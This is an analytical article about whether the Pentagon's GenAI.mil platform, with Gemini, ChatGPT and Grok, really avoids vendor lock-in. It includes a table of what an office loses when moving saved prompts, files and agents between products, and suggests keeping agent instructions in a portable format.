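The department wrote in August that adding Grok was "eliminating vendor lock". Vendor lock is dependence on a supplier that is too costly to leave. An official told Vincent that the department was building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". Eight months earlier, a defense official had told DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil looked like "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". "Stovepiped" is military slang for systems that don't connect to each other.

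These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because a department can have several suppliers while each of its offices depends on one. Suppose a logistics office has used Gemini since December and wants to move to ChatGPT. Neither August launch announcement mentions a tool for moving work between products, so the staff would probably have to transfer their work by hand.

| What the office has | How it can move it | What it has to redo or loses |
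|---|---|---|
| Saved prompts | Copy the text | Adjust the wording and check the new answers |
| Finished documents | Keep using the files | Almost nothing |
| Reference files | Upload them again | Check that each is the current edition |
| Earlier chats | Copy the useful parts | Corrections and context built up in the conversation |
| Agents | Paste the instructions into a custom GPT | Rebuild steps, schedules and sharing, then repeat all the tests |

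An office that only drafts emails could switch products in an afternoon, but one that relies on a dozen tested agents might need weeks, and its staff would have to relearn which mistakes to look for. People had already built more than 100,000 agents by April, when Gemini was the only product. Most were probably disposable, but the ones offices use every week are the hardest to give up.

New features can increase the dependence on a vendor. The department promised to eliminate vendor lock, and in the same announcement praised Grok's playbooks because they "capture and scale institutional knowledge". But if an office puts its knowledge into a playbook that only Grok can run, the office will have a harder time leaving Grok.

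The department as a whole has gained more. If Gemini fails for a day, people can still write memos with ChatGPT. If Google asks too much when its introductory price ends, the Pentagon can credibly threaten to send new users elsewhere, which it couldn't have done in July. Having alternatives also helped Hegseth in February, when he told Anthropic that he had other suppliers. Nobody on GenAI.mil lost work when he excluded Claude, but only because Claude had never been on the platform. An office that had built its agents on Claude would have had six months to replace them.

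The Pentagon has several suppliers but less variety in contract terms, because its January strategy rules out any company that insists on its own limits, however good its model is. That is a reasonable choice for a military, but it leaves fewer alternatives, which weakens the protection that comes from having several suppliers. The events of February also showed that the Pentagon can lose a supplier for political as well as commercial reasons, and that it can be the one to remove the supplier.

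Hegseth's strategy contains a partial remedy. He told program managers to buy AI systems whose parts they can replace "at commercial velocity", with documented connections that another company can use without the original supplier's help. On GenAI.mil, this could mean storing every agent's instructions, reference files and tests in a common, government-owned format, so that any approved model could run the agent. But a common format can include only what all the products support, so an agent that relies on a feature unique to Gemini would have to do without it or stay on Gemini.

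Offices don't have to wait for such a format. They can keep a plain-text copy of each agent's instructions in their folders, along with the files it uses and the documents they tested it on. The CDAO could then check the claim about vendor lock by rebuilding 50 heavily used Gemini agents in ChatGPT and Grok, and publishing how many hours it took and how many agents passed their old tests.
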